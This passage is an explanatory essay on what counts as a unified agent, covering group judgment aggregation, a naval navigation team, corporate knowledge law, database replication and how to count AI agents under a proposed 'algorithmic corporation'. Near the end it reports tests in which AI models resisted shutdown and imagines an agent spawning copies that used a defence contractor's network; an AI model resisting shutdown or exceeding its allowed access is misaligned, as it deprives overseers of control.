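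The simulated lizard fits the self-maintenance account slightly better than one might expect, because the pattern marks its own boundary. Cells stay alive only if they or their neighbours are mature. However, the process runs on a computer, and nothing the lizard does helps to keep the computer on. The lizard also does not act on its surroundings, which are just empty cells. In that respect it is more like the regulation of blood glucose than a hungry animal's search for food.

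A stronger test for a goal would be to permanently freeze some of the cells through which the lizard normally regrows its tail. If the other cells regrew it by a different route, that would be closer to what Fulda means by pursuing a goal. The evidence would be stronger still if nothing in the training had resembled this obstacle.

Simulations of movement come closer to agency in another way, because the simulated bodies act on their surroundings. *Neuroevolution of Decentralized Decision-Making in N-Bead Swimmers* (2024) modelled microscopic swimmers made of beads, each controlled by its own small neural network. An evolutionary algorithm selected networks that moved the whole chain efficiently, with no bead directing the rest. The same networks also worked in swimmers with very different numbers of beads. The beads push against a fluid, and the chain moves as a whole. However, the researchers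 chose to reward swimming, and a swimmer doesn't need to get anywhere to keep running. A swimmer that had to find its own fuel would be much more like a bacterium.

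## Studies of organisations

The parts of an organisation are people, who are clearly agents. It is less clear whether the organisation is also an agent, because people carry out everything it does, such as signing a lease or steering a ship.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit gave the best-known defence of group agents in their book *Group Agency*. They apply the goals-and-representations account of agency to groups. Lewis-Martin (2022) reports in *What kinds of groups are group agents?* that List and Pettit also require a group agent to be able to survive changes in its membership.

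A group has no brain, so it needs another way to form beliefs. In *Collective Wisdom*, List says that this takes an organisational structure, which could be a voting procedure, rules for deliberation, or anything else that lets the group make joint declarations. Expert panels and courts with several judges have such a structure, but a random crowd of pedestrians does not. The most obvious procedure is a majority vote on each question, but this can produce inconsistent group judgments even when every member's own judgments are consistent.

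### Three votes and a contradiction

Suppose Ann, Bill and Cath run a housing co-operative. They have to decide whether the boiler is unsafe and whether the co-op can afford a new one. They have agreed to buy one if and only if both are true.

| | p: the boiler is unsafe | q: the co-op can afford a new one | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | yes | yes | yes |
| Bill | yes | no | no |
| Cath | no | yes | no |
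| Majority | yes | yes | no |

By majority vote, the co-op holds that the boiler is unsafe and that it can afford a new one, but denies that both are true. None of the three members holds this contradictory set of views. The co-op can't act on all three judgments, because the first two together require it to buy a boiler and the third rules that out.

Legal scholars noticed the problem in the 1980s. A majority of judges may find that there was a valid contract, and a different majority may find that the defendant broke it, while only a minority finds both and so holds him liable. Lawyers call this the doctrinal paradox. Pettit called the general version the discursive dilemma, because it can affect any group that bases its decisions on reasons. The inconsistency can also build up slowly. If the co-op voted on p in January, on q in March and on the purchase in May, each vote would look sensible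 when it was taken, even if the three were inconsistent together.

### Why no other voting rule helps

Other rules besides majority voting have this problem too. List and Pettit (2001) proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that no procedure can meet all of a few modest conditions for a group of two or more people who judge p, q, "p and q" and the negations of these.

- **Universal domain.** The procedure has to work for every combination of individual judgments, provided that each member is rational. A rational member accepts either each proposition or its negation, never contradicts herself, and accepts whatever follows from what she already accepts.
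- **Anonymity.** If members exchange their sets of judgments, the result stays the same.
- **Systematicity.** The group's verdict on a proposition depends only on what the members think about that proposition, and it depends on this in the same way for every proposition.
- **Collective rationality.** The group's own judgments meet the standards of rationality that apply to the members.

The co-op's votes prove this for three people. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that the verdict on a proposition can depend only on how many members accept it. Two members accept p, two accept q, one accepts "p and q", and one accepts "not p".

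Suppose two votes are enough for the group to accept something. Then it accepts p and q separately, so it has to accept "p and q", which has one vote. One vote must therefore be enough too. But "not p" also has one vote, so the group contradicts itself by accepting both p and "not p".

If two votes are not enough, the group doesn't accept p, so it has to accept "not p", which has one vote. One vote is therefore enough, so the group must also accept "p and q", which also has one vote. But "p and q" implies p, which the group doesn't accept.

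Much the same argument works for larger groups with an odd number of members. The argument is simpler for groups with an even number. If half the members accept p and half reject it, p and "not p" have equal support, so the group must accept both or neither.

In a follow-up paper, List and Pettit (2004) compared their theorem with two older results about preferences. The Marquis de Condorcet observed in the eighteenth century that majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem of combining rankings extends far beyond majority voting.

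### Ways out

A group that wants consistent judgments has to give up one of the conditions. The co-op could vote only on p and on q, and deduce the rest. It would then buy the boiler, although two of its three members think it shouldn't. This would break systematicity, because the verdict on "p and q" would depend on votes about other propositions.

The co-op could instead vote only on whether to buy a new boiler, without taking a position on safety or funds. It would reject the purchase, but would have trouble explaining this to a worried tenant, since most members think the current boiler is unsafe and most think there is money to replace it.

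Another remedy is to require a majority of more than two thirds. To contradict itself, the co-op would have to accept p, q and "not both". If more than two thirds of the members supported each of these, fewer than a third would reject each one, so at least one member would accept all three, which a rational person can't do. In a group of three, however, more than two thirds means everyone, and Ann, Bill and Cath agree on nothing, so their co-op would have no view.

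They could also let Ann decide everything. Her judgments are consistent, so the co-op's would be too, but the co-op would give up anonymity and have an overall controller.

List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, considered groups whose members can be lined up so that, on every question, all those who say yes are on one side of all those who say no. If the number of members is odd, the person in the middle is always in the majority, so the majority's judgments are the same as hers and must be consistent. Ann, Bill and Cath can't form such a line. Each is alone on one question (Cath on p, Bill on q and Ann on "p and q"), so all three would have to stand at an end, and a line has only two ends. Discussion might change their views enough for them to form one, but no procedure can guarantee that it will.

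Perhaps the most natural remedy is feedback, where someone points out when a new vote conflicts with earlier ones and the members decide what to change. The co-op could decide that the boiler is safe after all, that money is too tight, or that it should buy the boiler. Any of these decisions would make its judgments consistent, but would also overrule a majority.

A group might try to save time by making earlier votes binding, but then three people who never change their minds can produce three different sets of judgments, depending on the order of the votes. If the co-op accepts p and then q, it has to buy the boiler. If it first votes against the purchase and then accepts p, it has to reject q. If it votes against the purchase and then accepts q, it has to reject p.

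### Is a feedback procedure a controller?

The feedback procedure regulates the group in the same sense that hormones regulate blood glucose. It checks whether the votes are consistent and changes what happens next if they are not.

A part that gathers information from all the others isn't an overall controller unless it also directs them. In a co-op, a secretary who keeps the minutes and announces conflicts between votes gathers information from every member but gives no orders. Any member with a good memory can do this job, so it doesn't require a secretary. A secretary who also chooses which vote to reopen has far more power, because that choice can decide, for example, whether the co-op buys a boiler.

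The theorem gives some support to Arnellos and Moreno. Systematicity is a kind of local rule, because it requires the group to settle each proposition using only the votes on that proposition. Rules like this that also treat members alike can't keep the whole set of judgments consistent in every case. To guarantee consistency, something has to respond to how the propositions fit together, and Arnellos and Moreno could call it a regulatory centre without a location.

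But the theorem doesn't require a specialised subsystem, because members can also integrate their judgments by talking until they agree, with all of them taking part equally. The theorem also applies only to systems that make judgments about logically connected questions, so it has very little bearing on clover.

There is also a puzzle about how a group first gets such a procedure. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, points out that on Pettit's theory, a collection of people becomes an agent by undertaking to reason as a group. That looks like something only an agent could do, and the group isn't one yet. An obvious answer is that each person can agree separately to follow the procedure, or a founder can write the rules and others can go along with them, so the group itself doesn't have to do anything. If a founder writes the rules, someone outside the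 group has supplied its unity, much as Mordvintsev's team did for the simulated cells.

### Pettit's test

Pettit distinguishes five elements of group agency. The group must pursue its purposes flexibly, and its members must acquiesce in this. It must also authorise a voice to speak for it, construct what that voice will say, and be able to make commitments. The discursive dilemma is chiefly a problem about constructing a voice. A supplier can't do business with a co-op that says on Monday that it will buy a boiler if p and q are true, says on Tuesday that both are true, and refuses on Wednesday to buy one.

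Pettit had already made a stronger claim in *How to Tell if a Group Is an Agent* (2014). He says that evidence that something is an agent can come from how it interacts with its impersonal environment or with other people. Both kinds can be relevant for an individual person, but he thinks that in practice only a group's direct or indirect dealings with others can establish that it is an agent. He concludes that all the group agents we recognise can make contracts and commitments, and that they are agents in their own right and not just fronts for individuals.

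Someone who watched the co-op's building from across the road for a year would see a boiler arrive and a hedge get shorter, which would also happen if three tenants were each looking after their own interests. There would be much better evidence that the co-op had a policy of its own if it answered a letter with a promise of payment, and a treasurer who hadn't been at the meeting later paid.

The claim is less convincing for groups in general. A bee swarm can't sign a contract, and the best evidence that it acts as one agent comes from watching it choose a box and fly there. Pettit could restrict his claim to groups of people, whose members are clever enough to imitate a group agent without forming one. But a company whose only owner is also its only director can borrow money and sue its customers, and we needn't suppose that it has any attitudes beyond the owner's. A capacity for commitment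 seems to show that some agent is behind the contract, but not whether that agent is the group.

### A ship loses its gyrocompass

Edwin Hutchins, who studies how people think at work, recorded a group on the bridge of an American naval helicopter carrier, which he calls the *Palau*. The group reorganised itself partly without meaning to.

Keller and Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, describe how a ship's crew normally navigated near land. A team of up to ten people worked out the ship's position about every three minutes. Two sailors, one on each side of the ship, sighted three landmarks and read their bearings from a scale connected to the gyrocompass, which shows true north. A recorder wrote down the numbers and repeated them aloud. A plotter then drew the three lines on a chart, and the ship was in the small triangle where they crossed. The navigator and his assistant supervised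 all this, but no one was ever aware of everything that was going on.

As the ship was entering harbour, a breakdown in its engineering plant disabled the gyrocompass. The sailors could still measure the angle between a landmark and the ship's bow, but turning that into a true bearing now took some arithmetic:

true bearing = relative bearing + compass heading + deviation + variation

A heading read from a magnetic compass needs two corrections. Deviation corrects for the ship's own magnetism, and variation corrects for the difference between magnetic and true north. If a landmark is 40° to the right of the bow, the compass reads 20°, and the corrections are 1° and 14°, the true bearing is the sum, 75°. Working out three landmarks separately takes nine additions. But if the ship isn't turning, the compass heading and the two corrections are the same for every landmark, so adding them once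 and reusing the result reduces the total to five.

Dividing up this work was therefore a problem the team had to solve while the ship was moving. Hutchins (1991), in *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, reports that they searched chaotically before settling into a stable new arrangement, which in retrospect looked like the work of a good designer. Some of it came from conscious reflection, but he argues that the division of the mental work arose without it, as each person adapted to what his task seemed to require. In his view, the organisation discovered the solution before any of its members did.

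The evidence is unusually detailed for a real emergency. In a review of Hutchins's book, Bruno Latour remarks that Hutchins used video and tape recorders to build a better laboratory on deck than psychologists have indoors. But he studied one team on one ship, and the recordings capture only what people said and did, so they can't rule out that the plotter worked out a better system without saying so and began to use it.

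Even if Hutchins is right that nobody designed the new arrangement, it doesn't follow that the team was an agent. People who cut the corner of a lawn also make a path that nobody planned. In *Cognition in the Wild*, his book about the ship, Hutchins argues that socially distributed thinking may have cognitive properties of its own, and that organisation can give a group properties very different from those of its members. That seems true, but a production line can make more cars in a day than its workers could separately, and few people would call the line an agent.

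The team kept finding the ship's position after losing its usual means of doing so, which is better evidence of a unified agent. Fulda expects this of a system with a goal, and nobody has yet tested the simulated lizard's tail with this sort of obstacle. However, everyone on the bridge already knew that the ship needed its position, because the Navy had trained them to find it. Ten people who share a goal and can hear one another would probably look for another way to reach it, whether or not they make up an eleventh agent. They also had a navigator in charge, whose authority may have kept them at their posts while the new arrangement formed, even if he didn't design it.

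### What a bank knows

Courts must sometimes decide whether a firm knew something, because some crimes require knowledge. Between May 1983 and July 1984, James McDonough went to a branch of the Bank of New England 31 times and handed a teller two to four cheques at once. Each cheque was for less than $10,000, but the cash he received each time totalled more. American banks had to report any cash transaction above $10,000, and the bank reported none of these until May 1985. A jury convicted the bank of 31 felonies.

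The law punished only wilful failures to report, so the prosecution had to prove that the bank knew about its duty. The trial judge told the jury that an employee's knowledge counted as the bank's if he had acquired it in the course of his job. She added that the bank's knowledge "is the sum of the knowledge of all of the employees". If one employee knew one part of the reporting rule, another knew a second part and another knew the rest, the bank knew the whole rule, even if no single employee did.

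The bank appealed. Its lawyers argued that this would let a jury convict it merely for having a poor communications network that left half a piece of information in one department and half in another. Bownes (1987) rejected the objection for the appeals court in *United States v. Bank of New England*, saying that corporations divide their knowledge into compartments and that a firm can't plead innocence on the grounds that no single employee had put the pieces together.

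The rule at least avoids the discursive dilemma. The co-op's members had opinions, which can conflict, but people can only know things that are true, and true statements never contradict one another. Combining what a bank's employees know therefore can't give the bank contradictory views.

The bank's objection is stronger if the question is whether the bank was an agent that knew the rule. On the goals-and-representations account, agents act on their beliefs. If a teller knows half the rule and a manager knows the other half, and they don't share what they know, no part of the bank can act on the whole rule. Each employee responds only to their own situation, like two severed pieces of clover. In reply, Bownes explains why it would be bad to let firms escape punishment by keeping their staff ignorant. That is a good reason to hold a firm responsible for what it could have found out, but a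 weaker reason to say that it already knew.

Other judges have resisted the doctrine. In 2010, in a civil suit, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to let the government use it to show that a contractor, Science Applications International Corporation, had knowingly made false claims. The court thought doing so would impose liability for a loose kind of constructive knowledge that the statute didn't cover.

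To convict the Bank of New England, the jury had to find not only knowledge but also either that an employee had wilfully failed to file a report or that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its duties. The judge told jurors to assess indifference by considering what the bank did to inform its employees of the law, whether it checked that they obeyed, and how it carried out its policies. These facts concern how information moved through the bank and what the bank did with it, so they are much better evidence about the bank as a whole than a list of what each employee knew.

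The case is also a less clear example of collective knowledge than its reputation suggests, because there was evidence that particular employees knew the whole rule. A former teller testified that Patricia Murphy, a head teller, knew that McDonough's withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to report one because he was a good customer. Head office had sent branches a memo about reporting, and an auditor had discussed the subject with Murphy and another head teller. The jury could therefore have convicted the bank without combining what different employees knew. Oddly, it acquitted both head tellers of helping the bank to break the law.

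### Firms, markets and crowds

If a bank can be an agent, why is the market it trades in not one? A market does some of the things that make a body look unified. When frost ruins the coffee crop, the price rises, drinkers buy less and farmers elsewhere plant more, though hardly any of them know about the frost. Information from every part of the market affects every other part, and the market responds to a shortage by reducing it. Wentworth suggested that a market's preferences are like those of a committee with vetoes.

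Lewis-Martin treats talk of what the market demands as shorthand for a pattern in what people believe and do. He also does not count reading groups, friends or couples as proper groups. They share intentions, but what they do depends on the attitudes of the individuals. A proper group, such as a corporation or a university, sets the agenda and constrains its members. He cites Apple, where he says nothing fundamental changed when Steve Jobs died, and strikes, which he thinks would make no sense if a firm's goals were the same as its workers'.

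These examples show less than he claims. Apple had another chief executive ready, so its survival shows that a firm can replace the person in its most powerful post, not that it could manage without anyone there. A strike is a conflict between workers and the firm only if the firm is something more than its managers and owners; otherwise it is a conflict between the workers and those people.

His positive proposal builds on the self-maintenance account. He thinks writers on group agents have neglected individuation, and that a group agent has to mark itself off from its surroundings by being autonomous. This means its processes produce and sustain the whole system, which runs down if any of them stops. A business depends on its customers, but they aren't part of it, just as food isn't part of an animal until the animal eats it.

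This explains why a crowd of shoppers is not an agent, since nothing the shoppers do keeps the crowd in existence. It less clearly excludes the market, because buyers and sellers attract each other, and the market would collapse if either stopped coming. Lewis-Martin could appeal to the other conditions for agency and say that a market doesn't act on its surroundings in pursuit of a goal. Pettit's test excludes the market more simply, because nobody can promise anything on its behalf, whereas one can make a contract with a coffee company or with the firm that runs the coffee exchange.

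### Do only the members act?

An individualist will say that only the members act, in firms as much as in markets. Ann signs the order for the boiler, a teller hands over the cash, and a sailor reads the bearing. Bownes defended collective knowledge, but in the same paragraph he wrote that a corporation's acts are simply the acts of its employees at work.

List and Pettit reply that a group's judgment on a question can't be inferred from its members' judgments on the same question. They don't claim that the group contains anything besides its members and the way they are organised. If the co-op decides by voting on each premise, it concludes that it should buy a boiler, although most of its members disagree. Asking each member "should we buy a boiler?" would therefore give the wrong prediction of what the co-op would do.

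The individualist can fairly answer that this person asked too few questions. Three people's views on p and q, together with the rule they follow, fully explain the purchase. Sceptics about biological agents similarly complain that once the mechanisms are well explained, calling something an agent explains nothing more. As with organisms, the best reply is practical. The boiler company can predict the co-op's behaviour from what the co-op has said, without knowing who voted for what, and it can still do so after Bill moves out and someone replaces him.

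That works only as long as members vote for what they believe. Lars Moen, a philosopher who thinks that groups are agents only in a fictional sense, stresses that members can vote tactically. Bill doesn't want a new boiler. If he knows that the co-op will decide by voting on the premises, he can vote that the old one is safe, even though he doesn't believe it. Cath agrees that it is safe, so p fails by two votes to one and the co-op doesn't buy a new boiler. The co-op now officially believes that its boiler is safe, although two of its three members think it is dangerous. Anyone who takes this as the co-op's sincere view will misunderstand what it does next. For example, if Bill then votes to pay for a carbon monoxide alarm, one has to know that he thinks the boiler is dangerous to make sense of that.

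Treating an organisation as an agent is most useful when its members follow its procedures in good faith. Explaining its behaviour in terms of individual members becomes more useful as they start to exploit conflicts between the procedures. In many organisations, members presumably do some of both.

If the co-op counts as an agent, there are four agents in the building, since Ann, Bill and Cath are still agents when they vote. But the number of agents can't be worked out from who is in the room. If the same three people also ran a choir, with its own bank account and its own rules for making decisions, there would be five agents, because the co-op and the choir could disagree about whether the choir should pay rent for the hall despite having the same members.

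## Distributed software and AI agents in operation

A bank that kept its customers' balances on a single computer would have to close whenever that computer broke down. Large services therefore use replicas, which are computers that hold copies of the same data, so that a few can fail without customers noticing. Replicas are an unusually clear case of many parts acting as one, because engineers have defined exactly what acting as one requires and can check whether a system meets that definition.

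### Keeping replicas in step

The usual method is state machine replication, which the computer scientist Leslie Lamport described in 1978. A state machine is a program whose next state depends only on its present state and the next input. If s is the state, x the input and δ the program, then

new s = δ(s, x).

If all the replicas start in the same state and receive the same inputs in the same order, their states match after each input. Some replicas may run behind others, but they all go through the same states.

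The order in which replicas apply instructions matters. Suppose an account holds 100 and the bank sends two instructions, "add 50" and "add 10 per cent". A replica that adds the 50 first gets 150 and then 165. One that adds the 10 per cent first gets 110 and then 160. Both have run the same program correctly on the same instructions, but they now hold different balances.

The program also has to be deterministic. If each replica generated its own random numbers, their states could diverge even with identical inputs. Engineers avoid this by having one replica generate each number and adding it to every replica's list of inputs.

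Like replicas, clover tips share the same rules, but each tip is exposed to different light and soil. This helps the clover because its tips can do different things in different places, whereas replicas are useful because they all do the same thing.

### Agreeing on an order

Late messages and machine failures make it harder for the replicas to agree on one list of inputs. Most systems use majorities. With five replicas, an instruction becomes final once three have stored it. Because there are only five replicas, any two groups of three share at least one member, so every later majority includes a replica that has stored the instruction. The service can keep running after losing any two replicas. If a broken cable separates three replicas from the other two, only the group of three can accept new instructions.

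Raft, a method that Diego Ongaro and John Ousterhout published in 2014, uses an elected leader:

1. Raft divides time into numbered terms. Each replica has one vote per term, and a candidate needs three of the five votes, so a term can't have two leaders.
2. The leader puts customers' requests in order and sends the list to the other replicas. When a majority has stored a request, the leader carries it out and replies to the customer.
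3. The leader also sends out regular signals. A replica that receives none for a while starts a new term and stands for election.
4. Replicas don't vote for a candidate whose list is less up to date than their own. The winner therefore already has every instruction that was final.

Each replica waits a random time before standing for election. If they all waited equally long, they might all stand at once and vote for themselves, and none would win. The two identical buds had the same problem when both were in the sun, and private coin tosses helped them too.

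A Raft leader is an overall controller while it holds that role. It has little discretion, though, because it chooses the order of the requests but not their content.

Some systems have no leader. In Egalitarian Paxos, which Iulian Moraru, David Andersen and Michael Kaminsky published in 2013, any replica can propose an instruction. The replicas agree on an order only for instructions that affect each other. Other systems use only operations whose order doesn't matter. If customers can only make deposits, each replica can accept deposits on its own and share them with the others later, because adding 50 and then 20 gives the same total as adding 20 and then 50.

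That approach fails when a rule depends on the whole account. Suppose the balance is 100 and must never fall below zero. Two replicas that are out of contact each receive a request to withdraw 80. Each has a recorded balance of 100, so it approves the withdrawal, and the account ends up at −60. To prevent this, the replicas have to communicate before they pay out, or divide the money between them in advance.

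### A test for behaving as one machine

In 1990, Maurice Herlihy and Jeannette Wing defined a precise test called linearizability. A system passes if each operation appears to happen instantly at some moment between the request and the reply. A single machine that handled one operation at a time could then have produced the same record.

For example, a customer with a balance of 100 asks to deposit 50, and the bank confirms the deposit two seconds later. If her husband checks the balance during those two seconds, he may see 100 or 150. If he checks after the confirmation, he must see 150. If he sees 150 during the two seconds, nobody who checks after him may see 100, because no single machine could have given those answers in that order.

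The test uses only what customers can observe, namely when they asked, when they got an answer and what the answer was. The result doesn't depend on how the system is organized inside, so a group of five replicas can pass with or without a leader.

### What no program can guarantee

In 1985 Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved that there is a limit to how reliably separate machines can agree. They assumed that:

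- every message arrives eventually, but may take any length of time;
- the machines have no clocks that would let them tell a slow machine from a dead one;
- the programs are deterministic;
- at most one machine may stop, without warning.

Each machine starts with a yes or a no, and together they have to settle on one answer. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved that no program can both prevent conflicting answers and guarantee that the working machines eventually decide.

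The proof begins by showing that the starting votes can't always settle the outcome. With five machines, a line of six possible starts runs from all no to all yes, with one machine's vote changing at each step. If every machine starts with no, the answer should be no, and if every machine starts with yes, it should be yes. So if each start settled the outcome, two neighbouring starts somewhere along the line would give different answers. But the one machine whose vote differs between them might stop before it sends anything. The others then couldn't tell which start they were in and would have to give the same answer in both. At least one start must therefore leave the outcome open.

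The rest of the proof shows that an unlucky order of messages can keep the outcome undecided forever. Any waiting message can be delivered, perhaps after a few others, in a way that leaves both answers possible.

Agreement can still be common, because the unlucky order prevents it only by continuing without end. A program can escape that order by making random choices or by assuming messages usually arrive within a certain time. Raft never lets two conflicting lists become final, however late messages are, but it may go without a leader until the network speeds up.

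Making one machine the controller, or leader, doesn't remove the difficulty. If the leader's messages stop arriving, the other machines can't determine whether it has stopped or is merely slow, and they have to agree on whether to replace it.

### Forty-three seconds at GitHub

GitHub stores and manages code for software developers. Its *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018) describes what happened when maintenance work disconnected its main East Coast data centre from its network hub there for 43 seconds.

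GitHub kept its records in groups of databases. In each group, one database accepted changes and the others copied them. A program called Orchestrator, which ran on several machines and used Raft, chose which database accepted changes. During the break, the Orchestrator machines on the West Coast and in an East Coast cloud service formed a majority and assigned that role to databases on the West Coast. But the East Coast databases had already accepted some changes that hadn't reached the West Coast, including 954 in one of the busiest groups.

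When the connection came back, GitHub's applications started sending new changes to the West Coast, so each coast had records that the other lacked. By the time the engineers understood this, the West Coast databases had been accepting changes for nearly 40 minutes, and switching back to the East Coast would have put those changes at risk. But staying on the West Coast made applications in the East too slow, because every change had to cross the country.

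Engineers spent hours rebuilding databases from backups. Even after the East Coast databases had taken over again, dozens of copies were hours out of date, so what users saw depended on which copy handled their request. The service ran badly for 24 hours and 11 minutes. GitHub wrote that it ultimately lost no user data, though staff were still reconciling a few seconds of changes by hand.

Orchestrator worked as GitHub had configured it. Its machines reached consensus on which databases were primary, but that consensus didn't cover the records, some of which existed on only one coast. When a splitter plant's links die, the separation causes fewer problems because the fragments never have to merge their histories.

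### One machine is not yet an agent

Replication makes several computers behave like one, but that one computer may not be an agent. Five replicas of a bank ledger behave like a single ledger, and a ledger doesn't pursue goals. On the goals-and-representations account, the ledger fails the unity condition because one mechanical rule, δ, covers everything it does. It comes a little closer to being an agent on the self-maintenance account, since the replicas replace a failed leader by themselves. But they don't obtain their own electricity or repair their own disks, and at GitHub the engineers, rather than the software, decided to put data safety ahead of a quick recovery.

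Agents also don't need to behave like one machine. Someone who double-books lunch with two friends has kept inconsistent records, but she is still one agent. A bee swarm would do far worse on Herlihy and Wing's test, because scouts dance for different sites at once.

The test is still useful because it shows that systems with very different internal arrangements can look unified from the outside. If the program that the replicas run is an agent, replicating it well gives one agent on five machines rather than five agents. Whether the replicated system is an agent therefore depends largely on the program.

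### What there is to count in an AI system

People use the name of an AI product to refer to a model, an instance of it, or a system of many instances. The model is a large set of numbers, called weights, together with the design that determines how the computer uses them. An instance is one running copy of the model, with its own context and task. In a system of many instances, one may start the others and give them work, and the instances may run models from different companies.

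Even "one running copy" is ambiguous. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) distinguishes a physical instance, a piece of hardware running the model, from a virtual instance, the model as it runs in a single conversation, on whatever hardware. The two don't correspond one to one, because a data centre in New York may process one message of a conversation and another in Texas may process the next, while a single chip may work on many conversations at once.

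Instances of a model aren't replicas in the bank's sense. They share a program but receive different inputs, so two instances in unconnected conversations are more like severed pieces of clover. They may behave alike, but nothing that happens to one affects the other. A single conversation that moves between data centres is closer to replication. The transcript is the ordered list of inputs, and any machine with the same weights can work through it and arrive at nearly the same state. (The model chooses its words partly at random, but the transcript records the choices, as the list of inputs records a coin toss.)

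### Four ways of counting

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) begins with an imaginary household in 2030 that asks its AI agent to speed up a slow internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult models from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the household's network has been connecting through a defence contractor's network. Some of the instances involved no longer exist, and the rest say they followed their instructions.

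In a simpler version, the original agent and its seventeen copies consult three instances of one other model. The number of agents depends on how one counts:

| Counting by | What makes one agent | Number here |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Everything that runs the same model | 2 |
| Conversation | One instance with its own context | 21 |
| Shared goal | All the instances that pursue the same goals | 1 if all 21 do, more if not |
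| Legal identity | Everything that acts for one legal person | 1 if all 21 act for the same one |

Counting agents by their weights gives strange results when instances have opposed tasks. If one instance bargains for the buyer of a house and another for the seller, this method counts them as one agent negotiating with itself. Counting by conversation avoids this, but it treats seventeen copies working on one job as no more connected than seventeen unrelated copies. It also counts the instances on a long project as separate agents, even when each leaves notes for the next.

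Counting agents by shared goal fits the definition of an agent best, but it requires finding out what the goals are and being careful about what "the same goal" means. If two instances each have the goal of helping their own user, their goals are similar but give them no reason to cooperate. Legal identity is easy to check, but instances registered together may not have the same goals.

### A company run by AI systems

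Arbel and colleagues want the law to combine the last two ways of counting. Their "thin" identification connects each action by an AI system to a human who may be responsible for it. Their "thick" identification sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can give those units their own incentives.

They think thin identification isn't enough, because the owner may be abroad, dead or unable to pay, and even a careful owner can't check everything an agent does. If a shop employee attacks a customer, the law can punish both the employee and the shop, and they want a similar option for AI agents. For this to work, an agent only has to change its behaviour when a penalty would get in the way of its goal, and it doesn't have to be conscious.

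The penalty also has to reach the right agent. In one thought experiment, Anna and Betty are identical twins, and Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If instead both twins are satisfied as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will happily confess to what Betty did, and the law can deter them only by treating them as one agent and punishing both. The number of agents the law should count therefore depends on how the twins' goals are related, not on the number of bodies.

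The goals of AI systems are hard to trace because agents can work in swarms, combine models from different companies, copy themselves, and appear and vanish within minutes. An agent's weights, instructions and memories can also change gradually until nothing of the original is left. Researchers understand little of what happens inside the models, so they mostly have to infer goals from behaviour, which can mislead.

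Arbel and colleagues propose to avoid these problems with an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp. Humans would own it and AI systems would run it. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and a public registry would record its owners. It would act through digital keys:

1. The human owner gives a master key to one or more AI managers. Whatever they do with it counts legally as the A-corp's action.
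2. A manager can issue limited permissions to other instances. One might be able to inspect the network's settings but not change them, and another to spend up to $100.
3. Banks and other businesses check each permission against the registry before they deal with an instance. They don't need to know which model it runs or whether it is the same one as yesterday.
4. If something goes wrong, investigators trace the permission back to the A-corp and from there to its owners.

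This would solve thin identification. The more surprising argument, about thick identification, is that coherent agents would form without anyone working out the AI systems' goals. Any agent needs money and computing power to achieve its goals, and the A-corp holds both. A manager that gave full control to an instance with different goals could lose everything, so it has reason to share the master key only with instances that have the same goals.

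For instance, an AI manager that wants users to get help, whoever provides it, could safely share its key with exact copies of itself. If it instead wanted to be the one who helps, its copies would be rivals, and it should keep the key to itself. It could still employ them, with narrow permissions and some of the A-corp's resources as pay. Managers will sometimes misjudge whether sharing is safe, and their A-corps will then waste resources on internal conflict and run out of money. The A-corps that remain will tend to have coherent goals.

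Arbel and colleagues expect that the law would eventually have to require registration for AI agents that deal with the public. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never had a chance to check its credentials, and some businesses would rather not know whom they are dealing with.

### Objections to the A-corp

Lynn LoPucki, a legal scholar, has argued for banning businesses run by algorithms because he expects them to be useful mainly for crime. Arbel and colleagues reply that A-corps would make crime harder, since their owners would be on record. Maarten Herbosch thinks current agents need so much human supervision that there is little reason to treat them as legal persons. Arbel and colleagues say this already seems dated, and the rapid growth in the length of tasks that agents can complete supports their view.

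They also discuss the worry that an A-corp might behave well only until it was rich enough not to have to. They answer that the law could allow its assets to be monitored and confiscated, and that other A-corps would have an interest in stopping it. Another worry is that humans might gradually lose control of the economy. They reply that governments could tax A-corps and share out the proceeds, and that without A-corps the gains might go to a few AI companies anyway.

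The argument from selection is weaker than these replies suggest. Bankruptcy removes A-corps that lose money, but an A-corp with coherent goals can lose money, and an A-corp can profit from crimes that nobody detects. Selection also works slowly, as it does with clashing controllers in a body, and an A-corp could do enormous damage before it went bankrupt. Incentives can fail too. Arbel and colleagues admit in a footnote that a human owner whose aims differ from the AI managers' aims could take all the profits, leaving the managers little reason to protect the A-corp's money.

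An A-corp also gets much of its unity from whoever holds the master key. If one instance holds it and decides what every other instance may do, the A-corp has an overall controller and is little evidence about systems without one. If several instances hold it, they could face the discursive dilemma that List and Pettit found in group agents. In both cases the A-corp would be registered as one legal person, even if two managers with opposite goals were each trying to spend its money first.

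This may not matter much to a court, which mainly needs a party that can be sued. Arbel and colleagues also concede that instances inside an A-corp might care about their own survival as well as the A-corp's. They cite tests in which AI models that resisted shutdown resisted more when told that the machine held their only copy. They take this to suggest that some models' concern for themselves extends to their copies, though the models may just have been responding to a more dramatic instruction.

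### What people talk to

In a 2025 paper, the philosopher David Chalmers asks what people are talking to when they talk to a language model. He avoids the dispute about whether such systems have real beliefs by attributing "quasi-beliefs" to them. A system has a quasi-belief that it is raining if its behaviour allows us to interpret it as believing that it is raining, whatever else is true of it. Quasi-desires are defined the same way, and a quasi-agent has both.

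According to Beckmann and Butlin, Chalmers sets five conditions for the entity a user talks to when talking to a language model. It must actually process the inputs and produce the outputs, last through a conversation, have coherent apparent beliefs and desires, really have the quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires it seems to have, and be a single unified system. He rejects the model because it is an abstract object, doesn't change during a conversation and behaves very differently from one conversation to another. He rejects the hardware because one conversation can pass through many machines. A virtual instance fits better, but some services switch models partway through a conversation, so he prefers the thread, a series of virtual instances in which each takes over the conversation from the one before. The abstract of his Simons Foundation talk, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*,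 describes these quasi-agents as virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation.

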